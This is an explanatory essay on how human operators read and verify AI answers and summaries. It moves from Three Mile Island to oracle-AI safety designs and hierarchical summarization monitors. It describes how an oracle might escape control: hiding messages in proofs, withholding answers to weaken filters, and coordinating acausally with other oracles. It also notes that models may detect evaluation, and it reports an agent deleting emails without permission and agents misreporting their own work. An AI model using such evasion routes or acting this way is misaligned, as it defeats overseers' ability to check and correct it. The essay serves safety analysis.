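# How operators read AI summaries and answers, and whether they can verify them

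## What an operator sees and what accepting an answer involves

People who run complicated machinery rarely watch the machinery itself. They decide what to do by reading indicators, alarms, summaries and answers on a screen or panel. An *operator* here is anyone who reads a machine's output and must accept it, reject it or act on it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, were studying operators long before language models existed. One of their best-known cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

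### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The plant's second reactor had a relief valve on top of its pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. That morning the valve opened as it should when pressure rose, but it failed to close when pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. They did not heed other indications, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

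A signal showing what a valve was commanded to do usually agrees with one showing its actual position, because valves usually do as the control circuit directs. The two differ when the valve sticks open, but the command light looks the same as it would for a closed valve. Someone who looks at the light learns that the control system has tried to close the valve, but learns nothing about its actual position beyond what they already knew about how often such valves stick. There was already evidence that they did. A relief valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the valve at Three Mile Island had itself stuck open about a year before the accident. Three Mile Island added the light in response to its own earlier incident. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* counts the missing position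 indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

Other signs of the leak did reach the instruments. BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* lists hot drain piping, a filling sump, rising radiation in the containment building and falling coolant pressure. But operators had to put these signs together, and the control room made that hard. According to the Commission's findings, more than 100 alarms went off early on with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that registered alarms ran over an hour behind events.

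The light was only part of the reason the core was ruined. The operators also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, feared that the system would fill completely, and cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that without that cut, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The level reading measured the water in the pressurizer, but the operators used it to judge the water in the reactor as a whole, for which they had no instrument. A display can therefore mislead even when every part of it works, because it shows a command instead of a state or shows the state of the wrong thing.

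### Control rooms in 2026

A control room is usually a place where staff run a power plant, an electricity grid or a stretch of air traffic through displays, but the term can also cover anywhere a person supervises AI agents by reading reports on a screen. An engineer decided long ago what a pressure gauge measures, whereas a language model writes each report anew, so the reader has to work out every time which sentences rest on a measurement. "The fault is fixed" may describe a completed repair or only an attempted one, and an agent's report of its own work can differ from the log that the surrounding software keeps.

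The two kinds of room may merge. In its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society expects new small reactors to use AI and heavy automation to reduce staff, possibly with one control centre operating many reactors across a region.

So far, nuclear plants have used AI mostly for paperwork. The Russian-language account *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026) cites a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that AI was available for work at nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors by 2026 and in use at most of them. The most widely available tool is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which its developer Atomic Canyon (2026) opened to the whole North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. One part of NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and another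 finds earlier incidents that resemble a current problem. Answers cite the source records.

None of these functions operates equipment. In 2025, when an earlier version was being installed at California's Diablo Canyon plant, the company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told reporters that at that time there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant" (The Markup, *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used*, 2025). The plant hoped to save much of the roughly 15,000 hours a year that its staff spent searching records. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), presented at the US nuclear regulator's AI symposium in March, has a note on its title slide marking every screenshot of the tool as unverified output.

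However, AI tools for nuclear plants are moving beyond document search and toward diagnosing equipment. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant that, according to Nuclear Engineering International, should suggest likely points of failure in physical equipment. A competitor, Nuclearn (2026), launched a product in July that combines live sensor data with work orders and procedures to help staff diagnose alarms, and says several nuclear plants already use it. An error in a document search wastes an engineer's time, or does more harm if nobody notices, but wrong advice about which alarm to ignore is much closer to what happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

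*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the people who run one detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The ALICE experiment cannot take data unless this detector works, so staff watch it around the clock. They see mostly summary states and alarm panels, which several layers of software assemble from the raw status of circuit boards and power supplies. The assistant would read the same data, point out anomalies and propose remedies. At first it could only read, but later it could offer a few pre-approved commands, such as resetting a particular group of boards, each with a written justification and a preview of the low-level operations. After the operator confirmed a command, separate software would check it against the current state of the equipment and block it if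 the conditions were wrong, so neither the assistant's account nor the operator's confirmation would be enough to run it.

### Three grounds for accepting an answer

An operator can accept an answer because they have checked it, because they have checked the support given for it, or because the system has a good record on answers of that kind. In practice people mix these reasons, often without noticing which one they are relying on most.

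Checking the answer itself means comparing it with the thing it is about, regardless of the reasons given for it. A position sensor can show whether a valve is closed, and so can an experiment. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have shut the block valve, a second valve on the same path, which would have stopped the leak whatever the light showed. The staff at Davis-Besse shut theirs about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, with the reactor at only 9 percent power, and the incident had no serious consequences. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of a large number may take enormous computation, but multiplying them together takes a moment. Other answers can't be checked directly in time. If an assistant predicts that a pump will last until the spring shutdown, the operator has to wait until spring to test the prediction directly.

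When that isn't possible, the operator can examine the documents, data or reasoning behind the answer. NIVA provides citations for this purpose, and the troubleshooting tool is also meant to include them, so that engineers can compare each suggestion with plant records before they touch anything. This comparison shows whether an answer misreports its source, but not whether the source itself is accurate or complete. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island failed to state that coolant would keep escaping unless someone closed the block valve. An assistant that quoted and cited the procedure correctly would have repeated the omission. The CERN proposal addresses part of this problem by showing the operator the version and date of each document alongside the answer, and by having experts retire procedures that newer ones have replaced. A current document can still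 be wrong, or it can be right about pumps in general without explaining what this particular pump is doing.

The remaining reason to accept an answer is the system's track record. People accept a thermometer's reading without rederiving the physics, and they accept most of what colleagues tell them in the same way. A record supports a new answer only if someone has scored the earlier answers by other means, the new question resembles the old ones, and the system has not changed in ways that matter. The last condition is a problem for software that its makers update every few months. Mermer and colleagues plan to build a record by letting operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and to plot the resulting accuracy over time. This is sensible, but an operator who cannot recognise a wrong suggestion will mark it correct and raise the score. Marks that operators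 enter after an expert has found the actual fault would be much more useful. Atomic Canyon's launch announcement for NIVA gives no error rate, although six months of piloting may well have produced one.

*Verification* means finding reasons to accept an answer that do not depend on trusting the system that gave it. Any of these routes can qualify. A system's statement that it is highly confident does not qualify, at least until someone has compared such statements with results. An explanation that the operator finds plausible but does not check does not qualify either.

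### Four outcomes, sensitivity and criterion

Whatever their reasons, operators can accept a right answer, reject a right answer, reject a wrong answer or accept a wrong answer. Accepting wrong answers is called *overreliance*.

Psychologists describe such decisions with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Here the "signal" to detect is an error. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong answers that the operator rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers that the operator rejects. The theory supposes that each answer leaves the operator with some amount of doubt. Wrong answers arouse more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the operator needs a threshold above which to reject. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, in units of their spread:

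d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula assumes that doubt follows a normal curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, which is only approximately true of real data. The threshold is called the *criterion* and is usually measured as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is positive for someone who leans towards accepting.

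Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the operator rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 rejected answers are wrong, about one in four. Of the 875 accepted answers, 20 are wrong, or 2.3%, compared with 5% with no checking. Sensitivity is z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and the criterion c is about 0.51.

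This operator makes 885 correct decisions out of 1,000, while someone who accepted every answer without looking would make 950. The checking prevents 30 wrong acceptances but causes 95 needless rejections. Leaving aside the time it takes, checking is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a needless rejection (95 ÷ 30). That is surely true for a reactor valve, but probably not for a suggested change of wording. Percent correct is a poor measure of an overseer because it counts both kinds of error equally.

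The same operator could catch more errors by becoming more suspicious. If sensitivity stays at 1.53, raising the hit rate to 90% raises the false-alarm rate to 40%. The operator then stops 45 of the 50 wrong answers but also rejects 380 right ones. The operator would need greater sensitivity to catch more errors while rejecting fewer right answers.

Checking an answer or its support can help an operator tell right answers from wrong ones, because the result tends to differ between the two. An overall record of "95% right" doesn't help the operator pick out the 50 wrong answers in 1,000, because it is the same for all of them. The operator can use it to set the criterion, meaning how strong the evidence of error must be before rejecting an answer. With 19 right answers for every wrong one, and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the operator should reject an answer only when the evidence is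 more than 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the two factors cancel, and the operator should reject whenever the evidence favors error at all. A record broken down by kind of question, showing for example good answers on regulations and poor ones on pumps, does raise sensitivity somewhat.

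As a system becomes more accurate, a larger share of the operator's rejections will be mistaken if the operator's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. If only 5 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the operator would reject about 103 answers, and only 3 of those would actually be wrong. Someone whose doubts are unfounded 97% of the time will tend to doubt less, which is one plausible way to develop automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine produces.

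Sensitivity depends on the available signals as well as the operator. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light looked the same whether or not the relief valve had closed, so even the best-trained crew, using only the light, would have had a d′ of zero for a stuck valve. They could have distrusted the light and shut the block valve after every closing signal, but then they would have shut it even when the relief valve had closed normally. They needed another signal from the plant to tell the two cases apart.

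## How much the output channel should let through

The crew at Three Mile Island needed more information than their panel gave them, but some theorists have argued that very capable AI systems should give less detail and explanation. Their subject is the *oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. An oracle has no robots or internet connection, but its answers can still influence the people who read them. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, considered oracles strictly safer than general AIs, but warned that their users remain open to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on them.

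A long free-text answer gives an AI the most room to influence its reader. It might contain a bribe, a threat, or a helpful-looking plan with a side effect that the reader misses. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle maximises its reward, that being released brings the highest possible reward, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that can write anything will then write that output. Because nobody knows how persuasive a future system could be, they wanted designs that would be safe even in this case. They propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which picks its answer from a short fixed list, and a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

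### Measuring the channel in bits

The *output channel* is everything the system can send to the operator. If the channel allows n different messages, each message carries at most log₂(n) bits. A choice among eight valve settings carries 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A hundred such answers carry 300 bits, enough for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences. In ordinary 8-bit text coding, 300 bits would store only 37 characters, and a 1,000-character paragraph takes 8,000 bits.

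The count of possible outcomes has to include everything the operator can see vary. If the oracle may also stay silent, there are nine outcomes instead of eight, which raises the limit from 3 bits to 3.17. The delay before an answer can also carry information, unless the software releases every answer after a fixed time.

Length alone is a poor guide to how much freedom the system has. In Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, one entrant assumed that a formally correct proof could hold no hidden message. Someone replied that the system could easily hide one by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. Another commenter suggested demanding the shortest proof, which could still be long but would leave the system very little choice.

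Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes filtering answers at random. Suppose S possible answers are good enough for the task, and D of those are also dangerous. The operator draws a random rule that keeps each possible answer with probability 1/m, and accepts only an answer that the rule keeps. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most D/m, while about S/m acceptable ones remain. With a trillion acceptable answers, a thousand of them dangerous, and m set at 10 million, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 and about 100,000 acceptable answers remain. The answer can be as long as the task requires. However, nobody knows S or D for a real task. Fischer expects S to be vastly larger than D, because a plan for taking over the world is very hard to devise, but he says he has no concrete way of choosing m.

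### The low-bandwidth oracle

The designer of a low-bandwidth oracle first writes a list L of allowable answers and leaves out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. Alternatively, the designer estimates the length of the shortest dangerous message and allows only shorter ones. The oracle picks an answer, the operator reads it and acts on it, and at the end of the episode the oracle gets a reward that depends on the answer and on what happened afterwards. If the question is which stock will do best next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

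R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks on the list and r(o) is the final rank of the stock chosen. With eight stocks, picking the winner earns 1, picking the runner-up earns 6/7 and picking the worst earns 0.

The design assumes the list is harmless and the oracle has no other way out. It also assumes the reward is *episodic*, meaning the oracle chooses each answer only for the reward it will bring by the end of that episode. Without this last assumption, the oracle could split one 300-bit message across a hundred 3-bit answers, each harmless by itself.

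The question must have a list of possible answers, but the judging can be quite subjective. For example, an operator choosing a research project can fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines doing this with a million AI safety projects, a choice of about 20 bits. One entrant proposed having the oracle pick from a list that combines places in a program with types of bug. A group of experts then looks there.

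The design works badly for questions whose answers can make themselves true. If the oracle predicts that a stock will rise and investors then buy it, the prediction has partly caused the rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the answer that would have been best if the oracle had said nothing must still be the best once people have heard it.

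### Why a few bits can do a lot of harm

The number of bits measures how many messages the system can choose among, not what people do after reading them. The valve light at Three Mile Island carried only one bit, on or off, yet operators misread it, which helped the leak continue. A system that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" can cause a disaster by wrongly reporting "safe" once.

A short list of allowed answers limits harm only if the operator could tolerate every item on it. If all eight valve settings on a list keep the plant within its limits, even a malicious choice will do little damage. But if one of them drains the reactor, a 3-bit answer is enough to select it. Armstrong and O'Rourke ask whether an entry could help the oracle escape. A plant designer would also have to ask what each entry does to the plant.

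In the discussion of Fischer's method, the commenter Gwern described a plan for curing cancer that looks the same every time the operator requests it. The plan needs a database, and either of two respectable products would do, so the choice between them is one bit. One of the products has shipped with default passwords, and choosing it would make a leak of the oracle's own code likely. Another commenter objected that Fischer's filter would not give the oracle control of that particular bit. If two random answers survive the filter, the oracle can choose between them, but they probably won't differ in the way it needs. This objection seems right for a random filter, but it is much less reassuring about a list drawn up by a person, because people consult an oracle about the choices that matter.

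### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle leaves the length of the answer alone and removes the reward for influencing its reader. The oracle writes its answer, and then a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. With a small probability ε the answer stays hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the reward. In all other cases the oracle gets zero and its episode ends, and only then does the operator read the answer. The reward rule is

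R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer and S is a *proper scoring rule*, one that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. Squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)², is an example. Given an erasure, its expected value is

−Var(F | erasure) − (E[F | erasure] − o)²

The oracle cannot affect the first term, because nobody reads o. The second term reaches its maximum of zero when o equals the expected value of F in a world where the answer stays hidden. A persuasive message does not increase the oracle's reward, because either nobody sees the message or the reward is already fixed at zero.

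For this to work, the draw must be out of the oracle's reach, the reward must again be episodic, and the automatic scorer must resist tampering. The scorer is a weak point. In the forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a commenter objected that the design merely moves the difficulty to the scorer, which must be a machine that a superintelligence cannot manipulate, and that people cannot inspect the output because they have promised not to look. Another participant suggested settling the correct answer before anything sees the oracle's output, then using a measure of distance too simple to hack. That helps when the correct answer is a number, but much less when it is an essay.

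The operator can ask several questions at once and get answers of any length, provided that something can score them without human help. "Will this treatment work?" is a good question only if someone actually tries the treatment after an erasure. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions had the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves. An entry in *Contest* proposed asking for future news articles, partly to warn of disasters, but noted that the oracle has no incentive to predict a disaster bad enough to destroy its own scoring system. An operator who sees no disaster in the predicted articles could therefore be falsely reassured.

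An answer can also become wrong because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its baseline profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction if people did. The network's error fell to zero when the prediction was hidden and stayed well above zero when people saw it. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network learned to answer 6, and publishing that answer raised the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would have come true after publication was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

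Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world as soon as someone reads it. But asking for a prediction that will remain true after publication lets the oracle influence the outcome again, because several predictions may qualify. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Announcing 10% discourages everyone and makes 10% true, while announcing 90% makes 90% true. An oracle that chooses between them is deciding the company's future. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance. In one version, the set is the smallest range that includes every self-fulfilling value and stays correct however the reader narrows it down. The founder would be told 10% to 90%, which leaves the oracle no choice to abuse but doesn't tell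 her much.

### Objections and replies

When the draw hides an answer, the operator will want to ask again. An oracle that expects this will predict a world in which people read the second answer, which defeats the purpose of hiding the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the forum post announcing the designs, a reader asked why the oracle could not simply assume that all its later answers would be hidden too. The reply was that n erasures in a row have probability εⁿ and would probably make the people involved behave very strangely, so the oracle would be predicting a bizarre world. With ε at 1%, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times. Armstrong preferred to keep the ban and make ε smaller. A smaller ε means fewer scored answers, since only erasures produce them, and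 both the oracle's training and the operator's record depend on those answers.

**Coordination.** Suppose that 5 bits is the longest message known to be safe and the operator wants one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but the designer has checked only the 32 messages that each can send, not the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if the operator can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. Armstrong later conceded in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that oracles able to predict one another's choices could break both designs without communicating. Two counterfactual oracles could do this if each hid in its answer the design of a hostile AI that would reward the other. When the draw hides the first oracle's answer but not the second's, people may read the second answer and build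 the AI it describes, which then ensures that the first oracle gets the highest score. Armstrong added that whether this happens depends on how the oracles make decisions and on the precautions around them.

No one has observed oracles doing this, but Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes incidents in which AI agents coordinated toward goals nobody had given them. Unlike oracles, those agents could act directly.

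A commenter on Fischer's method pointed out that an oracle can choose which questions to answer, so it can send one bit per question however strict the filter is, or 1,000 bits over a thousand questions. An operator who got no answer would also naturally relax the filter by lowering m, and a deceptive oracle could wait until m was low enough to let a dangerous answer through. Fischer agreed, and thought the total could exceed the kilobyte the commenter had mentioned if people were tricked into asking more questions. His defence is to compare different oracles and scrap or retrain any that withhold answers. To get around this, all the oracles would have to follow the same deceptive strategy and correctly judge which answers people could find by other means.

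**Episodic reward.** Another reader of *Oracle paper* asked whether the scheme assumes that the AI will behave as intended. Armstrong answered that the designers supply the reward, so they can define it for one episode at a time and train the oracle that way. This reply is weaker than it looks, because training selects systems that score well, and a system may score well in each episode while pursuing a goal that extends beyond the episode. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that no one knows how to structure training to make it more likely. If so, the reward rules describe how an ideal oracle would behave, and an operator would still need evidence that the actual system behaves that way.

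### Short answers are hard to check

Restricting an answer to a few bits leaves little room for manipulation, but it also gives the operator little to check. An answer such as "Setting 5" includes no sensor readings to compare with the gauges and no reasoning to check for gaps. This doesn't matter if the operator can easily test the answer another way, as with the factors of a number or the location of a bug. Otherwise the operator has to rely on the system's track record.

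Adding an explanation gives the operator something to examine, but it widens the channel. A 1,000-character justification for a choice among eight settings increases the capacity from 3 bits to about 8,000 bits, and the oracle chooses which evidence to mention. Designers could limit both problems by having the oracle name only a setting and the plant's own instruments show the operator the relevant pressures and temperatures. This works only if the designers know beforehand which readings bear on the question.

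In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to make longer answers safe by changing how the system learns. Their proposed predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people read its predictions, so in theory it develops no preference about the results. It could then give the operator its main intermediate steps to check, along with the probability. Separate software withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too far. The rules for withholding are explicit, but they rely on the predictor's own estimates of harm. The safety proof depends on assumptions about training, and one crucial stage, which separates facts from things people have merely claimed, is specified only as a list of requirements.

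### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system has answered N comparable questions without a failure. If its true failure rate were p and the cases were independent, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

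| Cases without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A record of 1,000 cases without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of about three in 1,000. If a long record of N cases contains one failure, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/N.

An assistant builds a track record on routine questions much faster than on emergencies. If it diagnoses a serious valve fault four times a year and is right every time, after five years the operator can rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

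Like any track record, the bound applies only to new cases that resemble the old ones. In the worst case, a system behaves well when little is at stake and differently when a lot is, so a long record on unimportant questions provides no bound on important ones. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so staged emergencies may not show how a system would behave in a real one.

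Random checking deals with part of this. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a participant quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on choosing which cases to check only after the system has answered them. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot save its good behaviour for the cases that someone will check. The counterfactual oracle already works this way, because its hidden episodes are a random sample of all its answers. However, those episodes measure its accuracy when nobody reads the answer, and the experiment with the 26 companies shows how far that can differ from its accuracy when people do.

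Random checking also produces few examples of rare events. Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions are high-stakes, and the operator checks a random 5% of the answers. If none of those 5,000 answers is a failure, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.06%. But only about five of them concern high-stakes questions, and five answers without a failure give an upper bound of 45% on the high-stakes failure rate. Both bounds are compatible with a system that fails on 45 of the 100 high-stakes questions. To learn more, the operator has to check every high-stakes answer, which requires knowing in advance which questions are high-stakes.

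## How an AI summary is made and what a less able reader can do with it

An operator who can check only part of a system's work needs a way to choose which parts to check. One option is to have an AI read the full record and write a *summary*, a short text that the operator reads in its place. AI agents sometimes misreport their own work, but even an accurate summary leaves things out, and the operator usually can't tell what is missing.

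### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic launched a feature that lets its AI model Claude operate a computer. AI companies usually watch for misuse with classifiers, programs that score one exchange at a time for harmfulness. These work badly for a request to click a button on a website, because the user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Telling the two apart requires looking at the pattern across many requests.

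*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic summarized interactions with Claude in two stages. First, a language model reads a single interaction, meaning the user's input and Claude's response. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), with images mixed in. The model writes a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. In the second stage, the model reads them together, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm grade, which determines whether a person reviews the case, and citations to representative interactions, which the reviewer can open.

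Besides click farms, the method can find harms that nobody listed in advance. A classifier learns a fixed set of harms. People can't realistically read all the traffic it leaves unflagged, and doing so would also raise a privacy problem. The summariser has a list too, but it is also instructed to flag anything overtly harmful that the list omits. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not precisely cover.

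Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether harm had occurred. These are good results, but a second-stage report may draw on hundreds of summaries. If 2% of summaries have a serious gap, a report on 200 interactions would draw on about four incomplete summaries.

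Sumers and colleagues call their work early research and say that the quality of second-stage reports is harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. They kept the exact prompt secret to make the summariser harder to attack. A reviewer who agreed that a report suggested misuse then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and the reports proved highly reliable in practice. But this procedure mostly tests reports that suggest misuse. If the evidence of misuse is lost in the first stage, the final report won't mention it and nobody will read the original interactions.

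### How details vanish

Suppose each level of summarising keeps any given item with probability r, independently of the other levels. The item then survives k levels with probability rᵏ. If r is 0.8, it survives three levels with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so about half the items are lost even though each summariser did a fair job.

Later levels can't recover what an earlier one dropped, except by guessing. Information theory states this as the *data-processing inequality*, which *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies to AI memory:

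I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

Here X is the original text, Z is its summary, A is the answer to a future question, and I is how much information one of these gives about another. A summary can make the answer easier to find, but it cannot contain more information about the answer than the original does.

He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated r from the records of AI research agents. When a web search returned a single result, the agent's next message carried it forward 57% of the time. If every added level of agents kept that share, two levels would deliver 57% of what one agent reading everything would, three levels 33% and four levels 19%. These figures are probably too low for a deliberate summary, because results the agent had no use for also count as lost. He (2026) measured only this step and assumed that the others behave the same way. Anthropic's 98% is much higher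 partly because it measures whether the summary kept what a reviewer looking for harm would need.

In He's model, extra levels also help by reducing how much the top agent takes in, since an error that enters its context stays there for the rest of the task. With 10,000 findings, a single agent reads all of them, while the top agent of two levels reads only 100 summaries. Given both this benefit and the losses, the best number of levels in the model is two or three for typical sessions.

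The assumption that each level loses items independently is doubtful. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied *compaction*, in which an agent running out of context window replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the existing version. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Independent losses at the initial rate would have removed 2.92 by the tenth. Losses grew more slowly than this partly because the average mixes very different summarisers. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

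Uneven losses leave more items in total but fewer of the vulnerable ones. Suppose half the items always survive and the other, vulnerable half survive each level with probability 0.6. The average r is still 0.8, and after three levels 61% of all items remain instead of 51%, but only 22% of the vulnerable half remain.

Rare events are likely to be in the vulnerable half because they are mentioned less often and so have fewer chances to survive. If each mention has a 51% chance of reaching the top, an event mentioned five times has a 97% chance of getting there at least once, compared with 51% for an event mentioned once. A summariser that is short of space also covers more of the record by describing what usually happens, which lowers r for exceptions. At r = 0.5, an exception has a 12.5% chance of surviving three levels.

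There is some evidence that models do not always drop rare information from summaries. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that frequency alone did not predict what models kept. For example, adverse effects regularly appeared in summaries although only 26% of the source documents covered them. But one document in four is not rare by the standards of safety work, and a model could have learned that readers want to know about adverse effects. A kind of event that nobody has seen before is rarer, and a model could not have learned that readers want to know about it.

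Summaries also tend to drop prohibitions. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that compaction lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover the requirements from its own files, while the instructions about what to leave alone may exist only in the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. When a separate small model copied such constraints into their own list, over 90% survived in the three controlled settings, compared with 17% on average in ordinary summaries.

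Those summaries were for the agent's own use, but the same details matter to an operator. If a report describes what an agent did but omits what the agent was forbidden to do, it gives the operator no reason to object.

The order of the inputs also affects the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles leaned towards whichever article came first. Wang and colleagues found that instructions mostly survived better near the end. An operator could shuffle the inputs, run the summariser again and see what changes.

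Repeated summarising can add falsehoods too. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) had a model summarise court records and novels of over 100,000 tokens in pieces, then merge the summaries. A detail invented in an early summary can become source material for the next. Adding passages from the original at each round of merging made the final summaries more faithful.

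Keeping the original available also limits how much information is lost. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, had a small model read a long document containing twelve facts. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them with repeated summaries, and about 95% with an archive it could search. Citations similarly let a human reader return to the source, and some interfaces link each statement in a summary to its source. A statement in a summary that it is complete is no substitute for access to the source. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a summary which stated that all ten facts the agent was supposed to remember had been kept, but which contained none of them.

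### Forty-eight invented languages

An operator has to be able to use a summary, but may understand its subject less well than the system that wrote it. This problem becomes acute if AI agents take over AI safety research. They might produce 10,000 papers, logs and intermediate results, from which people would have to judge whether a new model is safe to release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could lead to a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is sabotaging the work. The research may contain errors nobody has noticed, and results that look like independent support for a conclusion may share the same mistake.

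In 2026, researchers tested a small version of this situation using 48 invented languages, which they built from grammatical rules found in real ones. Each language had a few rules that applied widely and some rarer exceptions. In one, "frog holds bird" is written in the order bird, frog, holds, and the word for bird takes the prefix *donu-* because it is an animal and the object of the verb. The negative particle is *fa* after a verb that ends in a vowel and *dani* after one that ends in a consonant.

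A strong model (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5) received 100 phrases with English translations, worked out the grammar and wrote a summary of limited length. A weaker model (Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B) then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases, or to judge whether a proposed translation was right. Every model had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey grammar.

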